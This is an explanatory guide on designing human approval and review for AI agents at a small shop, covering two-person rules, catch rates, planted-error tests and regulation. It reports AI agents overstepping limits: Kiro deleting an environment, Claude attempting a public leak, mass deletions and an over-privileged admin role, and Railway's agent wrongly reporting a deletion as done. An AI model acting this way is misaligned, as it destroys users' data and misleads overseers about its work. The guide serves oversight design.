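Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the outage affected one service, which shows customers their costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. In its view, any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same failure. In its statement, Amazon denies that AI was to blame but doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment.

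Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to make changes. In this case, however, it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The shop should likewise build a two-person rule into the production system, so that the rule applies whichever account the agent uses.

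In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website went down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an internal note that lists "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. According to the same report, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed wrong advice the tool took from an outdated internal page. The company denied that AI-written code had caused any of the incidents. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" in which changes to 335 important systems needed two reviews. Both accounts could be true if the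 reset applied whether or not engineers used AI tools, but the public reports don't make clear whether it did.

### What Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped

Anthropic describes three actions that its automated reviewer stopped within the company:

- **A leak.** An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- **A mass deletion.** During a long session, Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a large computer cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips.
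- **Excessive access.** Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

In each case, Claude then found a safer way or asked the user. None of the three began with a forbidden request, so they are hard to prevent by screening staff requests. Anthropic chose the examples, though, and doesn't say how many similar actions got through. It acknowledges that the reviewer doesn't eliminate risk, so it advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

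### Four rules for review

**The reviewer should approve a computed list of changes.** Before the agent changes anything, software can compare the current system with the proposed one and list every addition, change and deletion. As with the refund request, the reviewer should read this list rather than the agent's description. An agent might describe its work as "tidying up storage" when the list shows that it would delete the production volume. The software should compute the list again if the system changes after approval.

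Railway keeps a list of pending changes, and none takes effect until the customer deploys it. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) reported in May 2026 that Railway's own agent had erased a live database. Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded" and that it had never taken effect. If the bot was right, the list prevented the deletion, even though the agent had already reported it as done.

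**Promotion from staging to production should require a separate approval.** Someone who approves a change for staging has not yet seen how it behaves there. The promotion request should include the test results and the exact version that passed. The agent's account should not have permission to promote changes, so that the agent can't skip this approval.

**Deletion and access should require two people.** The benefit depends on whether they check independently. If each catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, two independent reviewers would catch about 25%. If each catches 59.6%, the rate in Yan's experiment, they would catch about 84%. They will catch fewer if each relies on the other, as happened with the Illinois brief.

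For the earlier request to delete a test database, two reviewers at the lower rate would reduce the expected loss from $500 to about $373, so the shop would still need the separate backup. The shop could also have one reviewer confirm which database the command would delete and the other confirm that the backup works.

**Read-only diagnosis should not need approval.** An agent that must ask permission to read every log will slow down a repair and tire whoever has to answer. Infrastructure as Code, a blog on managing computer systems, describes a July 2026 gathering of software specialists. They broadly agreed that agents are good at working out what is wrong but are not yet trusted to decide on the fix. Some participants objected even to letting agents suggest a fix, because a confident proposal can make a person settle on it too early. The shop could have the agent present its evidence before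 its proposed repair.

### A working example

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with similar rules, which scientists use to build and run large computations on computers that many research groups share. It has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and suggests changes. At "approve", the default, it acts but asks before certain steps. At "autopilot", it never asks. The designers have not moved any kind of action to autopilot.

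By default, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because a file there could change the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting any computation to the shared machines, even if the user has turned off confirmations for routine commands.

The software also tests each edited program for errors and stops computations whose settings don't suit the machines they would run on. This saves the user from approving jobs that would fail anyway.

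In one case, a computation to reconstruct images of a black hole failed twice. The agent read the logs and found that three of the four software packages the computation needed were missing. With the user's approval, it rebuilt and tested the packages, then ran the computation again. All 55 jobs succeeded less than an hour after the first failure. The user had made only two requests.

The agent works under the user's identity, so the facility can trace every job to a person and the agent never has more access than that person. This arrangement makes sense where each scientist already has narrow rights. It would be risky at the shop if the owner's login could delete everything, and Kiro caused trouble while using its operator's permissions, so the shop's agent should keep its separate account.

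Thareja and colleagues acknowledge that the system has mainly been used by developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software. They chose the cases themselves and did not compare the system with other ways of working. The cases show that unrestricted diagnosis can work alongside required approval for changes, but they do not show how many mistakes the approvals prevent.

### Whether approval makes changes safer

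A serious argument against adding approvals comes from DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google. In its surveys, organisations that required an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve changes tended to deliver software more slowly, and DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often.

A likely reason is that a board sees a change late and knows little about it. If the board meets once a week, changes also pile up and go live together, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a fault. The surveys show only a correlation, and an organisation may have set up a board because its failures were unusually expensive. The research also predates today's agents.

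Participants at the gathering in July went further and questioned line-by-line review by colleagues. Nobody in one session could cite data on how many defects such reviews catch. Most participants wanted to move the checking elsewhere rather than stop it. People would define a correct result beforehand, and automatic tests would check whether the software produced it. An agent's freedom would then depend on how easily someone could detect and repair its mistakes. These views are the opinions of an invited group, not measurements.

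The case against human review is strong for routine changes that can be reversed. If an agent corrects a spelling mistake on an online shop's checkout page, tests and a gradual release give better protection than a committee. The case is much weaker for deleting data or granting access, because a test that fails afterwards may come too late. A colleague who knows the system and can answer within minutes should review those changes.

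### When waiting costs more than acting

In an emergency, the time spent waiting for a reviewer is part of the cost of the review. If *w* is the loss while the agent waits, the earlier test becomes:

**p × d × L > c + w**

In the earlier case of a website that fails at three in the morning, suppose the shop loses $300 in orders an hour and reaching an employee takes 40 minutes, so *w* is $200. His review costs another $10. Restarting the server has a 2% chance of doing $1,000 of further damage, and the employee would catch half of such mistakes. Waiting for him would prevent $10 of expected loss and cost $210, so the agent should restart the server.

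The agent could also try to restore the site by deleting files from a full disk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this destroys $500,000 of data, and the employee would catch only 13.6% of such mistakes. His review would prevent $680 of expected loss, so it is worth waiting for. But an expected loss of more than $4,000 would remain, so the shop should not let the agent delete files from the disk at all.

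The shop should decide in advance which actions an agent may take without approval in an emergency. Restarting the server and restoring the previous software version are good candidates because both are narrow and well understood. Infrastructure as Code gives the example of a managed database that expands its own disk when it runs out of space, which has worked for years without anyone approving each expansion.

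An alarm outside the agent should activate these powers. Otherwise, the agent could declare an emergency whenever it got stuck. The credential problem at PocketOS, for example, was in staging and could have waited. The alarm should also wake an employee, and the extra access should expire after half an hour. If one restart doesn't work, the agent should go back to reading logs until the employee arrives. Someone should review the agent's actions the next morning.

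People may also need a faster way to approve urgent repairs. The shop could let one employee approve an urgent repair at night and have a second person review it the next day. Deletions and new logins should still require both people's approval beforehand.

### One database change from proposal to release

Suppose the shop stores the delivery address for each of its 60,000 orders as a single block of text, and its courier now wants the postcode in a separate column. It is safer to add the new column, start using it, and remove the postcode from the old text only if there is a good reason to. Replacing the old column with new ones in a single step is the more obvious method, but a mistake could then destroy the addresses.

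| Stage | Reviewer | Evidence shown | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes the proposal | None | The purpose and a computed list: one column added, none deleted | Discard it |
| Agent tries it in staging | Automatic tests | Test results, the time taken and a rehearsal of the undo step | Rebuild staging |
| Software adds the empty column in production | A developer | The list, computed again for production, and the date of the last successful test restore | Remove the empty column |
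| Software fills in the postcodes, 1,000 orders at a time | The developer, once for the whole job | The number of missing postcodes and 50 random addresses beside the results | Clear the new column; the old addresses remain |
| New shop software uses the column for 5% of orders, then 25%, then all | The developer approves the start and each increase | Failed deliveries and label errors for the old and new versions | Return to the old version |
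| Software removes the postcode from the old text, a month later | Two people | Proof that no program still needs it there, and a restored copy of the backup | Restore from the backup |

Staging contains invented addresses, so it may not show how untidy the real ones are. The shop should have the software stop filling in postcodes if more than 2% of a batch has none, so that an employee can look at the addresses before it continues. The agent shouldn't guess the missing postcodes, since a plausible but wrong one could send a parcel to the wrong town.

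During the gradual release, the new version should write the complete address to the old column as well as the postcode to the new one. Otherwise, the old version could not read the latest orders, and switching back to it would cause a second problem.

A small shop learns less from a gradual release than a large shop does. If it receives 200 orders a day, a release to 5% of orders covers only ten. A fault that spoils one label in ten has about a 65% chance of showing up on the first day, but a fault that spoils one in 1,000 has only about a 7% chance of showing up in a whole week. The developer should therefore also test unusual addresses, such as those abroad or without a house number.

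The last stage is the only one that deletes information, and the shop gains almost nothing from it. The shop could keep the old column, which would take up only a little storage space. If it wants to remove the postcodes, it can first hide the column from every program for two weeks. If something stops working, the developer can make the column visible again within minutes. The two reviewers can then approve the deletion knowing that the shop has already run without the column.

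## Evidence to require before a review point is removed

After a few months, the employee who approves the agent's emails may hardly ever change one. This can mean either that the agent writes good emails or that the employee has stopped reading them, so the shop needs evidence that distinguishes the two before it drops the approvals and gives him other work.

### One type of action at a time

The shop can extend the agent's authority in stages. Suppose it starts with replies to questions about existing orders and sends 50 of them a day.

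| Stage | What happens to the agent's replies | Evidence needed to move on | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without effect | Nobody sends them; the employee writes his own, and someone compares the two | 300 comparisons with no mistake by the agent | Customer-service manager and owner |
| With approval | Each reply goes out after the employee approves it | 3,000 reviews with no mistake found, by someone with a good catch rate | Customer-service manager and owner |
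| With sampling | Replies go out at once, and he checks a random share afterwards | Clean samples, to keep the permission | Customer-service manager, every month |

While the agent only drafts replies and none are sent, the employee shouldn't see its draft until he has sent his own reply, because the draft could influence him. His reply then provides an independent answer to compare with the draft, which the later stages lack. A difference isn't always the agent's mistake, since the employee may have misread the order. This stage also can't show how a customer would have responded to the agent's reply or what the agent would have done next.

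An agent's good record with order questions is little evidence that it can handle complaints, where mistakes are different and do more harm. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies written with the consulting firm Capgemini, advises starting with work where errors do little harm, people can reverse them, and everyone agrees on what a good result looks like. It also calls for testing the agent in a copy of the live system, under conditions that include tool failures, missing information and attacks.

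The playbook gives each agent two accountable people. A deployment owner answers for the agent's results, and a risk owner approves the agent's initial authority and every later extension. At the shop, these could be the customer-service manager and the owner. For changes to the website, the lead developer would take the manager's place. The employee who reads the emails should report what he has seen, but he shouldn't sign off on removing the review, because he may want to be rid of the task or fear for his job. If the two signatories disagree, the review should stay.

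### How many clean trials are enough

If an agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it handles *n* emails without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound, and it works out at roughly:

**3 ÷ n**

A run of 300 emails without a mistake supports the claim that an agent's error rate is below 1%, because an agent with a rate of exactly 1% would get through that many only about one time in 20. Supporting a claim of "below 0.1%" takes 3,000 emails without a mistake. At 50 emails a day, the 300 emails take six days and the 3,000 take 60. Even with a true error rate of 0.1%, the agent would send about one wrong email every 20 days.

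After one mistake, the shop can still use its record, but the bound becomes about 4.7 ÷ n, so it needs about 475 emails instead of 300 to support "below 1%". Starting a new count makes sense only after someone has fixed the cause. If the shop simply restarted after each mistake, an agent with a true error rate of 1% would eventually produce 300 clean emails in a row, on average after about 1,900 emails, or 39 days.

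The shop also has to decide how low the rate needs to be. In the earlier test, a review pays when p × d × L is greater than *c*. Here p × d is the share of emails in which the reviewer finds a mistake. If he has found none in *n* reviews, that share is probably below 3 ÷ n, so each review prevents a loss of less than 3 × L ÷ n. This is less than the cost of the review once:

**n > 3 × L ÷ c**

At $0.50 a review, the number of clean reviews depends heavily on what a wrong email costs:

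| Loss from one wrong email | Clean reviews needed | Time at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 120 | Under 3 days |
| $500 | 3,000 | 60 days |
| $5,000 | 30,000 | 600 days |

In each case, the evidence costs about as much as three mistakes. For the $5,000 emails, keeping the review or reducing the possible loss would be more sensible than waiting nearly two years for it.

Rare actions may never produce enough evidence. If the agent deletes a test database twice a week, it will take almost three years to reach 300 deletions and almost 29 to reach 3,000. A short clean record can't justify removing the check on such an action, so the team has to rely on a credential that can't reach the production database.

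An error rate also counts all mistakes equally. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of what a bank's agent may do and how well tests support it. The record includes "floors", which are conditions the agent must meet however good its average is. For example, a coding agent fails if it attempts a single catastrophic action during the test. The shop could set a similar floor for sending one customer's details to another. The proposal is a working draft without results from real banks, and it leaves open how many test runs an agent needs when errors could be serious.

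### Where the inference fails

The 3 ÷ n bound holds only if the trials resemble the future work, the agent stays the same, the trials are independent, and someone would have noticed any mistake.

Test material is often easier than real work, as Yue found when her agent moved from a small test inbox to her real one. If the shop collects its 3,000 emails in September, it learns little about December, when parcels are late and customers are angry. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies to present conditions. An agent's authority can become too wide when conditions change, even if the agent stays the same. For example, a sound test of a trading agent in calm markets may not justify letting it trade during a crash.

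The shop can look for such weaknesses. Hsu and colleagues recommend testing the agent with conflicting instructions, outdated data, failed tools, instructions hidden in outside material and requests beyond its job. Fifty awkward emails from last December would be a good start. The shop should report those results separately, because 50 difficult cases would hardly affect an average that includes 3,000 easy ones.

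*A changed agent* needs new evidence. Under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, the record covers a whole deployment, meaning a particular model version with its tools, credentials, settings and surroundings. A new model that could behave differently normally voids that record. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, the results of a 60-day trial stop applying at about the time the trial ends.

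A quicker method is to run saved emails through the new version without sending the replies, then have someone read every reply whose meaning has changed. This could take a day instead of two months. It would miss mistakes that both versions make and mistakes on kinds of email that aren't in the saved set, so the shop should still bring back approvals for the first few days.

Suppose also that 200 of the agent's 300 clean replies are about the same broken-down lorry. Because they are nearly identical, they provide little more evidence than one reply would. The shop then has about 101 separate trials, and the upper bound on the agent's error rate is about 3% instead of 1%.

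Separate trials can also miss a problem that builds up gradually. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 reported incidents in which the interaction between people and AI systems broke down. In one, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give things away, until the business went broke. Testing each request with a fresh copy of the agent wouldn't have reproduced that history, so the shop's trial should include some customers who write back several times.

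### What the approval log reveals

Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, but a high approval rate doesn't show that they check each one carefully. Hsu and colleagues don't accept a rule requiring approval as proof of review. They look for logs showing that reviewers take time over decisions and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, they classify the agent as one that does the whole job and asks for help only when it is unsure, regardless of its settings.

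*Approval time* is the clearest warning sign. Reading a 120-word email takes about 30 seconds, so an employee who approves it in three can't have read it all. A long approval time is weaker evidence that he did, since he may have been on the phone. The shop should look at individual times as well as the average. If he approves half the emails in two seconds each and the other half in 58, the average is still 30 seconds.

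The *edit rate* is the share of drafts the reviewer changes. If it drops from 20% to almost zero without any change to the agent, the reviewer may be losing interest, or customers may be asking simpler questions. A high edit rate doesn't prove careful checking either, because a reviewer can polish the greeting and miss a wrong delivery date.

The shop would see a *rejection rate* of zero if the agent made no mistakes, but also if the reviewer approved everything. The rate is more informative alongside customer complaints. If three customers in a month report mistakes in emails that the reviewer approved without changes, he isn't catching them.

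Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which patterns reliably show careful review, or where to set the thresholds. They also want safeguards against using the figures to punish staff. Punishment would be unfair and would make the figures less reliable, because an employee who must spend at least 30 seconds on each email can wait 30 seconds and click without reading it.

### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

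A more direct test is to plant mistakes and count how many the reviewer catches. Once a day, the software could replace one draft with a version containing a known error, such as another customer's order number or a delivery date that has already passed. The software must block the planted email even if the employee approves it, then show him the error immediately. He should know that the shop runs these tests, but not which emails are tests.

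If he catches 12 of the first 20, his measured catch rate is 60%. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the shop should keep collecting results before it relies on the figure.

The catch rate changes what a clean record means. If the reviewer stops a share *d* of mistakes, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is about:

**3 ÷ (n × d)**

After 3,000 clean reviews by someone who catches 60% of mistakes, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is 0.17%, so the agent could still be making one mistake every 12 days. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the same log gives a bound of 0.74%, or about one mistake every three days.

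The earlier cost calculation can also mislead for this reason. A reviewer who reads nothing will find no mistakes in 3,000 emails, and the calculation will correctly show that his review isn't worth paying for. That doesn't mean the agent can work without review. The shop may need a different reviewer, fewer emails for him to read, a clearer approval request or a narrower permission for the agent.

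Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are if they are easier to spot than real ones. Frequent planted errors can also make people more alert than usual, which may be one reason Yan's participants did better than Anthropic's testers. Planting an error in one of every 50 emails is probably rare enough to avoid this, though the best rate is unknown. Hsu and colleagues leave open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. The World Economic Forum recommends rotating approvers and running similar exercises with known answers.

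### When to bring a review back

Removing a review should require two signatures, but anyone on duty should be able to restore it. A week of unnecessary approvals takes the shop a couple of hours of reading, while a week without a needed review could lose it several customers. The shop should agree beforehand on what triggers restoring a review, because people who have just saved time will be inclined to explain away a bad result.

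| What happens | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| A customer receives someone else's data | Requires approval for every reply at once, until both signatories lift it |
| Two minor mistakes turn up in a month's sample | Requires approval until someone has found the cause and a new trial is clean |
| The supplier changes the model, or the shop adds a tool | Requires approval until the saved emails and the first live ones pass |
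| The number of emails doubles, or customers start asking about something new | Requires approval for the unfamiliar emails |
| The reviewer catches fewer than half of the planted errors | Stops counting his approvals as evidence and changes how the review works |
| The manager who signed leaves | Requires approval until a successor signs |

If the employee checks five of the 50 daily emails, he sees 150 in 30 days. With a true error rate of 0.1%, the chance of finding two or more mistakes in this sample is only about 1%. Two mistakes are therefore good evidence that the agent has become worse, or was never as good as the trial suggested.

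Sampling detects a decline slowly, though. If the error rate rises to 2%, the agent sends one wrong email a day, and a sample of one in ten takes ten days on average to include an error. The employee might then overlook it. It would be safer to check half the emails in the first month and to count every complaint about a reply as evidence.

Restoring a review must also affect actions already waiting. Suppose the employee approves a £120 refund at noon, and at three o'clock the owner lowers the agent's limit to £50. The refund shouldn't go out at five just because it was approved earlier. Shajari's solution is to number each version of the agent's authority and have the payment system refuse any action approved under an old number. This worked in Shajari's tests, but they only covered a check placed in front of a simulated stockbroker. The protection also works only if the system that carries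 out the action can check the number.

### Authority that spreads, and permission that expires

An agent's authority can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that in 44 of their 695 incidents, permissions or decisions that people had delegated for one purpose gradually extended to others. In 28 of the 44, the agent was leading the work rather than responding to a person at each turn. The incidents come from public databases, so these figures reflect what people reported, not how often this happens.

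Sometimes a permission remains in place after the reason for it has ended. Microsoft's Copilot continued to return stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. In other cases, the agent inherits a person's position. Wang, Zhu and colleagues include the disputed Kiro outage at Amazon in this group because, on their reading, the agent took over an engineer's place in the approval process as well as his access. A rule requiring a second person's approval doesn't help if the software treats the agent as someone exempt from it.

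The shop's agent may have access to past orders to answer customers' questions. A year later, someone asks it to pick out customers who might buy a more expensive kettle. The credential still works, but nobody has decided whether the shop may use the data that way. Each permission should therefore state its purpose, and a new purpose should need a new signature.

Authority can also spread when one agent calls on another. The World Economic Forum's rule limits the second agent to what both have permission to do. A marketing agent that can't see payment records then can't get them through the customer-service agent. Under the playbook, companies should also cancel an agent's credentials when they retire it, so that no forgotten agent keeps its access.

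An expiry date limits how long a problem that these precautions miss can continue. In both of Hsu and colleagues' worked examples, the evidence is valid for one month or until a significant change, whichever comes first. They also mention letting the record lapse after a fixed number of days unless someone confirms it again. For the shop's order replies, renewal could require a clean sample, the latest planted-error results and a list of everything that has changed. If the manager doesn't renew the permission in time, the software should require approval for the agent's replies again instead of switching the agent off, so that customers still get answers.

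Renewal can also become a routine click. A manager with 20 permissions to renew every month would sign 240 times a year and might soon stop looking at the samples. Monthly renewal makes sense for messages to customers, but every six months is enough for sorting mail into folders.

### What the authorities ask for

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the three main official and semi-official texts with the force of law. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

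The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, including amendments made by the Digital Omnibus on AI. An agent that answers questions about kettles probably isn't high-risk, but one that sorts the shop's job applications could be.

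The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of this bias. They call the division of responsibility between providers and the organisations using the systems asymmetric. Awareness is a weaker requirement than a measured catch rate, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still approve a bad email. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, overseers must also be able to stop the system or override its decision. The same article quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

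Singapore offers guidance instead of legal duties. The government's January announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes recommendations for organisations that deploy agents. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, these include limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and defining the checkpoints that need human approval. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator revised the framework on 20 May, adding practices and case studies on topics such as automation bias and third-party agents.

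The World Economic Forum's playbook has no official force, but it deals most directly with removing a review. Under the playbook, a company has to define in advance what evidence would justify more autonomy, tie that evidence to a particular version of the agent, and obtain new signatures for each extension. Incidents and changes in the agent's purpose, tools or surroundings trigger a new decision. The company also has to show that the agent is useful, for example that it works faster or makes fewer errors than people, since there is little reason to accept a new risk for no benefit. The playbook leaves the thresholds to each company, so the shop still has to work out whether it needs 300 clean trials or 3,000.

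### Whether to grant full autonomy at all

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people increase as users give up more control, and that safety risks are particularly worrying. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond limits people set in advance. On this view, no amount of testing is enough, because the agent can do things that nobody thought to test.

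The incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied partly support this. When agents acted with high autonomy, they sometimes harmed people who had never used them, and some of the harm couldn't be undone. But all 12 kinds of failure also occurred at low autonomy, which accounted for 453 of the 695 cases. They conclude that reducing autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than preventing it. The comparison doesn't show whether autonomy makes harm more likely, because it doesn't include how many people used each kind of system.

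The case for letting agents act alone rests largely on the weakness of human supervision. The World Economic Forum's playbook notes that agents can act faster than people can review, and that supervisors tire or lack the expertise to judge what they see. Supervision weakens further when a system works well. One example is a driver who died in a crash after using Tesla's Autopilot for months. His hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes Autopilot was engaged on his last trip, despite repeated warnings.

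Hsu and colleagues therefore argue that an agent which acts without approval may be safer than one that depends on an inattentive person, if software enforces the agent's limits and it has a tested way of failing safely. Their example is software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, too fast for a person to take part in each decision. Needless review also takes time that the employee could spend on complaints that need his judgement. Approving 50 replies a day at 30 seconds each takes about 100 hours a year.

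Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the three lowest of their five levels of permitted autonomy, where the agent at most carries out work under supervision. The two highest levels need much stronger justification because people no longer watch the individual steps, and failures then come mainly from badly chosen goals and limits. Zheng and colleagues also want companies to be able to reduce an agent's autonomy as readily as they increase it.

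The two sides would agree on much more if they specified what they mean by autonomy. An agent that answers order questions without approval, but can write only to the customer on the order and can't issue refunds, is not fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense. Requiring approval for its answers after a good trial would waste the employee's attention. Mitchell and colleagues' objection is much stronger against an agent that can change its own permissions, because it could remove the limits that made the trial meaningful.

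Whether the limits will hold remains in dispute. PocketOS's token could do far more than the company's founder knew. Hsu and colleagues expect tests of real deployments to find similar surprises, such as permissions broader than the written policy. Before the owner removes the last approval step, someone should use the agent's own credential to try everything the agent is supposed to be unable to do, working in a copy of the shop's systems with the same permissions.
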